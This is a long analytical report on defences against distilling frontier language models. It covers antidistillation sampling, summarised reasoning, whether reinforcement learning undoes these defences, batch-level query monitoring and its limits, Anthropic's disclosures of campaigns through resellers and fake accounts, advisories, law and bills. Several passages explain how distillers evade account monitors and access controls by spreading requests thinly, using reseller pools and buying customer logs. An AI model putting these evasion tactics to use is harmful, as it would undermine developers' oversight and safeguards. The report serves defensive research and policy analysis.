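### The verdict on standard (a)

Under standard (a), training on the outputs must help a student no more than the same training without them. Lossless sampling clearly fails this standard. Antidistillation sampling appeared to meet it in 2025, but deleting repeated text reversed the result wherever the teacher stayed reasonably accurate. The published comparisons can't establish whether style corruption and most of the *DistillGuard* defences meet it, because they don't show how good the students were before distillation. However, a short rewriting step undid the style corruption, and the paraphrasing defence had no clear effect.

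The strongest evidence that standard (a) can be met comes from removing the reasoning from maths responses. But the experiment tested only one student model, assumed a careless distiller, and may have damaged the teacher's answers as well. Removing the reasoning also did not protect code, which the companies say distillers want.

These experiments used small students and at most tens of thousands of prompts, mostly in school or competition mathematics. A distiller with millions of responses could discard far more bad data, but long agentic tasks might be harder to check than maths answers. The experiments also trained students only to imitate the teacher, whereas Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning, which could let a student unlearn what a defence has taught it.

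## Do the defences survive further training?

Nearly all the tests of altered outputs scored the student as soon as it had finished copying the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a capable distiller would then train the student with reinforcement learning (RL), which might repair the damage a defence had done. They say that every earlier study they know of, including the evaluation in Anthropic's August risk report, stops before RL.

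Distillation followed by RL is common practice. DeepSeek went through three cycles of it to train R1, using the RL-trained model to write better examples for the next cycle. A distiller could use a rival's outputs in place of those examples. Nobody outside the accused companies knows how they train their models, so it is an informed guess that they run RL after distilling, but a company that can do RL has little reason to skip it.

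### Copying, practising, or both

To find out what a capable distiller would do, Javaheri and colleagues compared distillation and RL on eight small models, using the same maths questions for both. In distillation, the student learned to reproduce one teacher solution to each question. In RL, it generated its own solutions and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The teacher was usually a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with RL. The table gives average accuracy on three tests (GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH-500).

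| Student | Before training (%) | Distillation only (%) | RL only (%) | Distillation, then RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | not tested |
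| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | not tested |

RL beat distillation on seven of the eight models. The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, tended to write Python code and then make up the code's output. This often produced the right answer, so RL reinforced it. The teacher's solutions contained no code, so distillation removed this behaviour.

Distillation followed by RL did best on all five models where Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to try it, but it beat RL alone by only 0.5 to 1.3 points on the Qwen models, compared with 6.2 on Llama and 6.8 on Gemma. The Qwen results fit Lambert's view that a teacher matters less to a company with good RL of its own. Javaheri and colleagues consider Qwen a less reliable test case, because other researchers have found that some Qwen models improve under RL even when the rewards are meaningless.

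Other studies disagree about whether RL or distillation works better alone, and the answer depends on how well the RL is done. Among existing 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, one trained with RL averaged 93.6 per cent on the same tests, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.4, and another trained with RL on easier questions averaged 85.1. The objection to earlier tests requires only that RL still improves a student after distillation, whichever method works better alone.

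### Why copying helps practice

The usual accuracy score is called pass@1, the chance that a model solves a problem in one attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the score for a test is the average over its problems. Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and calculated pass@k for values of k up to 128.

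A model can score lower than another on pass@1 but higher on pass@k. In an invented example with ten problems, a student after RL solves five of them 95 per cent of the time and never solves the other five. Its pass@1 is 47.5 per cent, and its pass@128 is 50 per cent. After distillation, the same student solves five problems 60 per cent of the time and the other five 5 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is 32.5 per cent, but its pass@128 is 99.9 per cent, because 128 attempts at a 5 per cent chance almost always include a success.

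Further RL can't help the RL-trained student with the five problems it never solves, because it has no correct answers to reinforce. The distilled student solves these problems once in every 20 attempts, which gives further RL something to reinforce. Javaheri and colleagues found this pattern in three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. RL raised pass@1 more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k more at high k. RL after distillation gave the best pass@1.

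Their explanation starts from the two training objectives. Distillation brings the student's probabilities p close to the teacher's probabilities q by minimising the KL divergence

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log(q(y)/p(y)), summed over responses y.

This divergence becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher writes. RL often adds a bonus, weighted by β, for varied answers. Javaheri and colleagues show that maximising the reward plus this bonus is equivalent to minimising the divergence in the other direction, D(p ‖ p\*), where p\* is an ideal teacher that favours correct answers. For a reward r(y), p\*(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/β).

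Suppose a teacher solves a problem by algebra half the time and with a diagram the other half, and the ideal teacher does the same. A student that always uses algebra has D(p ‖ p\*) = log 2, about 0.69, a small penalty for ignoring the other method, but its D(q ‖ p) is infinite. Distillation therefore pushes the student to attempt both methods, including the one it often gets wrong, while RL lets it use only the one that works. Javaheri and colleagues call this explanation of the pass@k results speculative.

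*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* argues that evaluators should test defences by measuring how many problems a distilled student can solve in many attempts, because this indicates how good the student could become after RL. A defence might halve a student's pass@1 but leave its pass@128 almost unchanged, in which case a distiller with enough computing power for RL would lose very little.

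### Antidistillation sampling after RL

Javaheri and colleagues tested this on antidistillation sampling, which makes a teacher favour words that should harm a student trained on them. The student was Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RL. They used three strengths of the defence, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by a relative 10, 30 and 86 per cent. The scores are again averages over the three maths tests.

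| Student's training data | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher responses | 24.3 | 40.3 |
| Normal responses | 38.0 | 40.6 |
| Defended, teacher loses 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 |
| Defended, teacher loses 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| Defended, teacher loses 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 |

At the middle strength, the defence leaves the student 7.3 points worse than one trained on normal responses before RL, but that gap is gone after RL. The distiller didn't need extra RL to close it, so the defence added no measurable cost at this strength. Only the strongest version did lasting damage to the student, but it also removed 86 per cent of the teacher's accuracy, making the teacher useless to customers.

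But the last column also shows that distillation had hardly helped this student. After RL, the student trained on normal responses was only 0.3 points ahead of the one that hadn't been trained on the teacher's responses, so a defence had little benefit to remove. The differences are also within the experiment's noise. In the earlier comparison, almost identical training on normal responses gave 35.8 per cent before RL and 41.6 after it, instead of 38.0 and 40.6. The clearest sign of a benefit is on Minerva Math, one of the harder tests, where RL alone reached 36.9 per cent and the students trained on normal, lightly defended and moderately defended responses all finished between 39.2 and 39.4.

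In a second experiment, reported in an appendix, Javaheri and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B as the student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher, and harder questions. Unlike in the first experiment, distillation improved the student, so there was a gain for the defence to remove.

| Student's training data | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher responses | 12.1 | 24.3 |
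| Normal responses | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Defended, teacher loses 10% | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Defended, teacher loses 30% | 14.0 | 21.4 |

RL widened the gap this time. With the weaker defence, the student was 1.4 points behind before RL and 5.6 points behind afterwards. Both defended students also finished below the one trained by RL alone, which would meet standard (a), that the outputs cannot usefully train a student. That comparison is less certain, because the RL-only score is identical to Llama-3.2-3B's score in the comparison of eight models, which used easier training questions. The RL-only student may therefore have trained on easier questions than the defended students did.

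Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students may simply have had a worse teacher. They also doubt that any company would accept a 10 per cent loss of accuracy. Both points are reasonable, but the result doesn't fit the claim in their title that defences "easily break", and they acknowledge that antidistillation sampling "can in some cases be effective". A more careful distiller might have done better, because these students trained on the altered responses without the clean-up that Libon and colleagues found effective.

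### Summarised reasoning after RL

Companies that hide their models' reasoning usually still show customers a summary. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether a student learns as much from the summary as from the full reasoning. They used a small model to turn each summary into an approximate worked solution, then trained one student on these approximations and another on the full reasoning. Their first teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose full reasoning they could read, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B.

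| Training | Three tests, before RL (%) | Three tests, after RL (%) | Two harder tests, before RL (%) | Two harder tests, after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 2.2 | 24.3 | 2.9 | 16.1 |
| Full reasoning, then RL | 19.8 | 30.5 | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| Summary-based, then RL | 14.9 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 21.8 |

After RL, the summary-based student fully caught up with the student trained on full reasoning on the two harder tests, Minerva Math and MATH-500. Javaheri and colleagues emphasise these tests because distillers mostly want help with hard problems. On the easier GSM8K, the summary-based student scored 36.7 per cent, below both the student trained on full reasoning (48.7) and the one trained by RL alone (40.7). A second round of distillation and RL on harder questions removed this weakness, but the student trained on full reasoning then moved about 2 points ahead on the harder tests. Hiding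 the full reasoning therefore still put the distiller at a small disadvantage, though a much smaller one than the scores before RL would suggest.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with commercial models. Students trained on full reasoning from GPT-5 mini scored 19.9 per cent before RL and 28.8 per cent after, while those trained on full reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 19.4 per cent before and 29.1 per cent after. Students trained on summaries of the same models' reasoning ended up at a similar level. The researchers could not make the comparison for Gemini Flash 3.6 because they had only summaries. They reported the findings to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing.

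A control experiment supports their interpretation. When the small model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, training on those solutions brought no gain after RL, so the useful information came from the commercial models. But all of these results come from one student model. Qwen2.5 students scored the same after RL whether they had trained on full reasoning, on summaries or on nothing from the teacher, and the Gemma and Falcon models they tried were too weak for the test.

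If the finding holds for larger models, a distiller who can still collect summaries may not need many reasoning tokens. The fall in extracted reasoning tokens that The Straits Times reported in October may therefore overstate Anthropic's protection.

### Would larger models behave the same way?

The experiments that combined distillation with RL used students of at most 3 billion parameters, and all the tests were in mathematics. Rivals to the leading companies train models hundreds of times larger.

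Javaheri and colleagues reply that published work on larger models also finds that distillation gives RL a better start, and that a summary reveals the same information whatever the size of the student. This makes it likely that a large distiller would use RL, but it doesn't show that RL would erase a defence's effects in a large model. A stronger student succeeds more often on its own, which gives RL more successes to reinforce, but it may also have less to gain from the teacher, as the Qwen students did.

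Nobody appears to have published a replication or a detailed reply since the paper came out in September 2026. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest independent evidence, using a 72-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. Antidistillation sampling had little effect on a student that simply imitated 1,000 responses, or on one that learned to prefer the teacher's answers to its own, but it lowered the student's scores under a different method of choosing questions. This supports the general complaint that results from one kind of training don't carry over to another.

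It is weak evidence about RL, though, because Liu and colleagues did not follow distillation with RL on checkable answers. In their tests with a Llama teacher and student, accuracy under plain imitation also stayed roughly level as the number of questions rose from 100 to 10,000. The students may have been learning too little for a defence to make much difference.

It is unclear whether the defences would survive further training on agentic tasks. Javaheri and colleagues believe that similar attacks would work there, because an agent produces several visible intermediate results and summaries reveal a lot about its work. Software tests can also check the result of many programming tasks, which gives RL a reward. But RL needs occasional successes, and these become rare in long tasks. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, the student must get every step right, and a defence lowers its reliability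 on each step from 98 to 95 per cent. The chance of completing the task falls from 1.8 per cent to 0.0035 per cent. In 16 attempts, the student's chance of at least one success is about one in four without the defence and one in 1,800 with it. Real agents can recover from many mistakes, so the true effect would be smaller. Even so, damage that RL repairs easily in a ten-line maths problem might leave it with too few successes to start learning a long programming task.

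Where no program can check the answer, as in legal advice or essay writing, the distiller needs another source of reward and could pay experts or use another model as the grader. If the best available grader is the teacher itself, the distiller has to send the API many more requests, which gives the developer another chance to detect the distillation. A defence might therefore last longer on these tasks than in mathematics, but the experiments do not test them.

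### From single responses to groups of requests

Javaheri and colleagues conclude from their experiments and the dual-use argument that response-level defences probably cannot prevent distillation. They also cite the many distillation attacks reported in 2026 as evidence that existing defences fail. Those reports show that companies collected outputs despite the defences, but not how much the outputs improved their models.

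They still see some use for response-level measures. Summaries make distillers process the data first, and they reduce the risk of a model revealing passwords it has memorised.

To prevent distillation, they recommend batch-level defences, which examine many requests together for patterns that no single request would reveal. These defences could also catch misuse that doesn't involve copying responses, such as using a model to grade a rival's answers during RL, or sending thousands of prompts to find one that gets past its safeguards. RL can't undo them, because the distiller never receives the data.

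Javaheri and colleagues say that, as far as public reports show, companies detect distillation campaigns only in hindsight. They say the hard part is recognising related requests from many accounts in different places while the campaign is still running, and they haven't built a system that does this. Diao and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving similar requests from different accounts the same random seed, which doesn't require deciding who is a distiller.

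*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested how much a company could learn from the requests alone. The study added 50 simulated distiller accounts to real chat traffic, each sending no more requests than an ordinary user. Monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught essentially none of the simulated campaigns. Monitors that compared groups of accounts caught straightforward campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms about 2 per cent of the time.

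However, the distillers made up 14 to 50 per cent of the monitored accounts, far more than a real company would face. When distillers made up 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that worked well enough to use. The monitors also couldn't distinguish distillation from other coordinated work. A team testing a model from ten accounts set them off about as often as a distiller did.

Suppose a legitimate group whose requests look exactly like a distiller's appears in a share π of weeks, and the company tolerates false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. Then a monitor that uses only the requests can catch the distiller in at most α/π of weeks. For example, if the group appears in one week out of ten and the company accepts false alarms in one week out of a hundred, the monitor can catch the distiller in at most a tenth of weeks. Resellers that pass on real customers' requests are the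 hardest case, because their traffic may look just like ordinary use.

Khilar trained a 360-million-parameter student on the data from each campaign. The campaigns that no monitor caught produced gains of at most 4.4 points, 42 per cent of the 10.4 points gained from an easily detected campaign. But this test also stopped before reinforcement learning, so the objection that Javaheri and colleagues raise against response-level defences applies here too. The student might recover much of the difference through reinforcement learning.

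The distiller also kept much of its gain when it was detected early. The monitors typically caught the straightforward campaign in its first week, after about 1,640 requests. By then the student had gained 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9 it gained from 10,000 requests.

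## Can distillers be kept away from the model?

Access controls, such as identity checks, regional limits and bans, are meant to stop a distiller before it gets anything to train on. If they worked well enough to meet standard (b), that a distiller cannot get enough outputs, the distiller's skill at cleaning data or running RL would no longer matter. Khilar's monitors could use only the requests. A real company also sees payment cards, internet addresses and sign-up details, and since February 2026 some companies have described what they found.

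### The disclosures of February 2026

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported on 23 February came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

OpenAI and Google reported similar activity that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions.

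Anthropic said it was highly confident that it had identified each company correctly. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic used data attached to the requests to identify particular researchers there. Similar data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic checked the timing of the traffic against the company's published product plans.

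Anthropic described these kinds of evidence but did not publish any. Its post contains no internet addresses, account records, campaign dates or token counts, and no error rate for its detection. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a shared payment card points to an AI company or only to a reseller with many customers. One could be mistaken for the other, since Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), said that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

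None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Moonshot later told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model had improved through changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). This does not quite deny that Moonshot collected Claude's outputs. When the White House made similar accusations in April, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. China's commerce ministry later said that such claims had no factual or legal basis, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to hold back Chinese companies (The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, "Anthropic found 5,380 fake accounts").

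### More traffic after the bans

In February, Anthropic said it had built new detection tools and tightened checks on the student, start-up and security-research accounts that distillers most often abused. Its September report describes what it observed afterward.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
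| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

There is no figure for the seventh company, SenseTime. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times what Anthropic had attributed to it in February. This weakens the arguments that Rosenthal, Lambert and Sokhansanj based on DeepSeek's small share. However, part of the July traffic came from DeepSeek's customers, whose requests DeepSeek had passed to Claude without telling them.

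Some of the increase may reflect better detection, since a company can count only what it detects. But even if better detection explains all of it, the February measures didn't keep these companies out. Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Alibaba's case also shows how much can get through after a company has identified a distiller. In a letter to Congress of 24 June, Anthropic said Alibaba had taken about 28.8 million outputs between 22 April and 5 June, according to Hindustan Times' *How China is threatening US national security through AI theft*. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the June figure left out at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges, either because they came later or because Anthropic found them later.

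Companies tend to detect distillation only in hindsight. MiniMax's campaign is a partial exception, because Anthropic found it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But MiniMax took only 24 hours to move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model, so a ban that comes a few weeks after a release may miss the period that matters most to the developer.

### Why detection compares accounts

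Anthropic gives an example of the prompts it saw, an instruction to Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with real data and complete reasoning. Any firm that analyzes data might write this prompt. Anthropic treats it as a sign of distillation only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all target the same narrow skill.

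The number of requests from each account is often little help in identifying distillers either. The last column of the table below shows the average number of requests per account per day, calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, one instance | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
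| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | nearly 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

These are averages, and some accounts surely sent far more requests than others. But an ordinary person can send six or 26 requests in a day, and a programmer using an AI agent can send hundreds, so only Alibaba's average at its peak would clearly stand out.

Linking accounts makes weak signs useful. Suppose some feature of a request, such as a certain way of asking for reasoning, appears in a share p of ordinary requests and a larger share q of a distiller's. In n requests from ordinary customers, the number with the feature varies by chance around n·p, with a standard deviation of √(n·p(1 − p)). Measured in standard deviations, the distiller's excess is

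z = (q − p) · √n / √(p(1 − p)).

If p is 10 per cent and q is 12 per cent, 100 requests from one account give a z of 0.67, which could easily be chance. If the company can link 10,000 requests to one operator, z is 6.7, which is almost certainly not chance.

Resellers weaken this signal by mixing a distiller's requests with those of unrelated customers, as the network with 20,000 accounts did. If only a share s of the linked requests comes from the distiller, z is multiplied by s. If s is one tenth, the 10,000 linked requests again give a z of only 0.67, and the company needs a million to get back to 6.7. The formula also assumes that the company knows which feature to count, but the distiller can change its prompts.

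Moonshot's campaign was even harder to recognise from the wording of the requests, because real people had written them for their own purposes. For ten days, according to Anthropic, Moonshot passed requests to Claude from customers who thought they were using Kimi, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The evidence of distillation was in who sent the requests and what happened to the answers. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can ban the whole group instead of one account at a time.

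### Conversation logs from real customers

A distiller can avoid account-level detection by buying conversations that others have already had. Some resellers save their users' exchanges with Claude, usually without telling them, and sell the records. Anthropic says that SenseTime trained on transcripts from such vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. That reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it exists to collect conversations.

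These conversations are ordinary use, and the developer sees a customer asking for help with their own work. The logs are sold afterwards, outside the developer's systems. Tom's Hardware also concludes that purchased logs make distillation very hard to stop entirely.

Developers can still reduce the supply. If the reseller relies on stolen cards and false names, developers can ban its accounts, which stops new records from that source. They have less control over an app that pays for access legitimately and logs what its users write. They would have to forbid the sale of those logs in their contract with the app and then detect any sale.

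Logs are also less useful to a distiller than its own queries. The distiller can't choose the questions, so it may get thousands of similar requests for website code and almost nothing on the skill its model lacks. It also has to wait until enough customers have used a new model. A log contains only what the customer received, so if a developer hides its model's reasoning from every customer, the logs won't include it either. Changes to the output can therefore protect against distillation from logs, which account checks can't do.

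### What the American security agencies recommend

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory for American developers. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development and said it significantly shortened development time.

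The advisory supports these claims with lists of models and skills but no underlying evidence, and some of the details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so access controls don't apply to it.

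Distillers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. This costs less than paying for each request and spreads the requests so that no account reaches its limit. They also use resellers, known in China as "transfer stations". When one route closes, software automatically moves the requests to another.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the signs that the agencies want companies to look for:

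- use around the clock, without the pauses of a human customer
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost immediately
- a single subscription that handles as much traffic as a large business
- an unusual balance between subscription use and API use
- groups of accounts that behave alike, or whose identifying details suddenly change

A distiller can avoid most of these signs, but only by getting less from each account. An account used for eight hours a day produces a third as many exchanges as one used around the clock at the same rate. If Alibaba had kept every account to its earlier average of 26 exchanges a day, it would have needed about 115,000 accounts to reach its peak of 3 million exchanges a day.

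The agencies also recommend changing the answers that distillers receive. For suspected distillers, a company can vary its responses, show less reasoning, reach correct answers by different routes or write in an inconsistent style. It can also send their requests to a weaker model without telling them. Once it confirms that an account belongs to a distiller, it can secretly alter the responses.

Several of these methods resemble ones that did little in published tests. Paraphrasing barely affected Jiang's student model, and a short rewriting step undid the style changes that Ngo and Chattopadhyay tried. Serving a weaker model is different, because the better answers never reach the distiller. But the agencies report that distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees gave up on Claude Fable's cyber skills after its safeguards got in the way,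 and switched to Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

Another recommendation, differential privacy, adds controlled random noise to a model's outputs. Researchers designed the technique to hide whether any one person's record was in a dataset while preserving general patterns. A distiller wants those general patterns, so the noise would have to be strong enough to degrade the skill being copied, and customers would notice the worse outputs. Help Net Security notes that stronger protection can make a model less accurate and suggests combining it with other measures.

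Secret changes are also risky for customers. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It then flags 999 honest accounts, which is more than nine in ten of all flagged accounts. Reducing that number to about ten would require a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent. Customers banned by mistake will complain and alert the company to its error, but if they are secretly given a weaker model instead, they may never find out, and the error would go uncorrected.

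The agencies propose one exception: companies that change a model's responses should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators. Otherwise an evaluator might test the weaker model and report the results as those of the real one. This helps only the researchers and evaluators the company already knows.

### Identity checks, regional limits and shared warnings

Anthropic can now require customers to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It hasn't published how many accounts these checks have removed or how many distillers have passed them with fake documents. The 90 to 99 per cent fall it announced in October concerns reasoning tokens and doesn't isolate the effect of identity checks.

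What such checks add to the price depends mostly on how long each account survives:

added cost per exchange = cost of a new account ÷ exchanges before the ban.

In the February campaigns, each account made about 670 exchanges on average. If a verified false identity cost $50, an invented figure, it would add about 7.5 cents to each exchange, and all 24,000 accounts would cost $1.2 million, which a large AI company can afford. If Anthropic had banned each account after 67 exchanges instead, the same number of exchanges would have taken 240,000 accounts and $12 million. Detecting accounts ten times sooner raises a distiller's costs as much as making false identities ten times more expensive.

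A case that did not involve distillation shows how quickly a banned operator can return. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude for work on dangerous viruses. It also worked with partners to take down the relay networks behind the platform. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users also continued to reach Claude through partners that kept none of the content, so Anthropic had little to inspect.

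Regional limits have the same weakness. Most of the 5,380 accounts that Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and Alibaba's first pool used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. The limits do make bans easier to justify, because Anthropic only has to show that a customer is in the wrong country, not that it is distilling. But they probably also make distillers harder to find. Chinese programmers who just want to use Claude have to buy it from the same resellers, and their requests help hide the distillers' requests in the resellers' mixed traffic.

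The strictest limit on access has had the clearest success. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Few companies could afford to restrict their main product this way, but Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can protect an especially dangerous model for a while if it is willing to choose each customer.

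Companies could ban resellers sooner by sharing information, because a reseller's addresses and payment details may appear at one company before another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to exchange such information by April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Anthropic says partners helped confirm some of its attributions, but does not say how many accounts it caught sooner because of a warning.

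Competitors who agree on which customers to refuse also risk breaking competition law. Sokhansanj's commentary for the Institute for Law & AI proposes official guidance or a new law to protect companies that cooperate against distillers. An existing exemption covers sharing cybersecurity information, but Congress had extended it only to 30 September 2026 while it considered a longer renewal.

### What existing law covers

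Copyright protects works with a human author. A model can't be an author, so copyright covers its answers only where a person contributed enough of the expression. Copyright does protect the developer's software code, but a distiller never sees it. Sokhansanj warns against extending copyright to a model's answers, because this would give AI companies control over text they didn't write.

Patent law isn't much more useful against distillation. Training on a model's answers doesn't by itself copy a patented method, and according to Sokhansanj, the leading developers haven't claimed that it does.

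Trade-secret law protects information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, but a model's ordinary answers go to anyone with an account. A developer's best argument is that someone with thousands of coordinated accounts can learn more than any normal customer could, which is the reasoning in *Compulife v. Newman*, the case about the copied insurance quotes. But that case concerned a private database and copied code. Sokhansanj knows of one lawsuit claiming that tricking a model into revealing hidden information was trade-secret theft, and the parties settled before the court reached that question.

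He adds that the argument would be stronger if distillers could obtain private reasoning in full, but in July 2026 he saw no evidence that they could. Two months later, Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing that. OpenAI also says it disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA. If these accusations are true, a developer could argue that it had tried to keep the reasoning secret and that the distiller had used a trick to get it. No court has tested this argument, and it wouldn't cover ordinary answers.

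Distillers often break the developers' terms of service. These are private contracts, and Sokhansanj objects that if every breach counted as theft, the word "theft" would have no limit. Companies in China that use accounts in false names are also hard to sue for breach of contract.

Sokhansanj sees more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law, because it deals with how someone got into a system. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the law concerns whether people were allowed to see the information, not why they wanted it. A customer who pays for an account and secretly trains on the answers therefore probably does not break this law, but someone who returns under a false name after a ban may. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's details to get past the login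 of a public website. Anthropic claims that resellers use stolen login details and API keys, which would be close to what the *Cuomo* defendants did.

For this reason, Sokhansanj wants governments to act against illegitimate access and leave distillation alone. Fraud is easier to define than improper learning, and a rule against fraud wouldn't hinder researchers and small companies that distil openly. He also thinks it would be unfair to let AI companies learn from everyone else's writing and then stop others from learning from theirs. But his approach wouldn't cover distillers who break no access rule, or most buyers of logs.

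As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have sued a Chinese company over distillation. Even a successful lawsuit might achieve little against a company with few American assets, though lawsuits could work against resellers and hosting firms under US jurisdiction.

### Bills and sanctions

The American government has moved more slowly than its statements suggest. In his April memo for the White House, Kratsios promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that this would frighten Chinese developers.

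The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced in April. It would direct the government to identify companies in China and Russia that improperly copy American models, and to consider sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without opposition that month. It was not yet law on 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

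Critics say the US bill against AI model theft relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at any time (何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, "US bill against AI model theft raises concerns and may hinder innovation"). The critics want it to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. The bill would also create a public list of offenders. The critics want a published summary of the evidence for each name, because the government might otherwise rely on the AI companies' word.

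A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. Its sponsors introduced it on 22 October, and it went to the House science committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Congress was also negotiating its annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes measures on China that might be included, but these concern chip exports.

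Sanctions need no new law, because the Commerce Department can already put a company on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying it with listed technology without a licence. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that a government panel had approved adding these firms, but the administration had held back to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, just after Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable, Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions and listings. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation in November, the department referred it to earlier statements, including Bessent's (Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). Sokhansanj expects sanctions to work better as punishment or as a bargaining tool than as a way to stop distillation.

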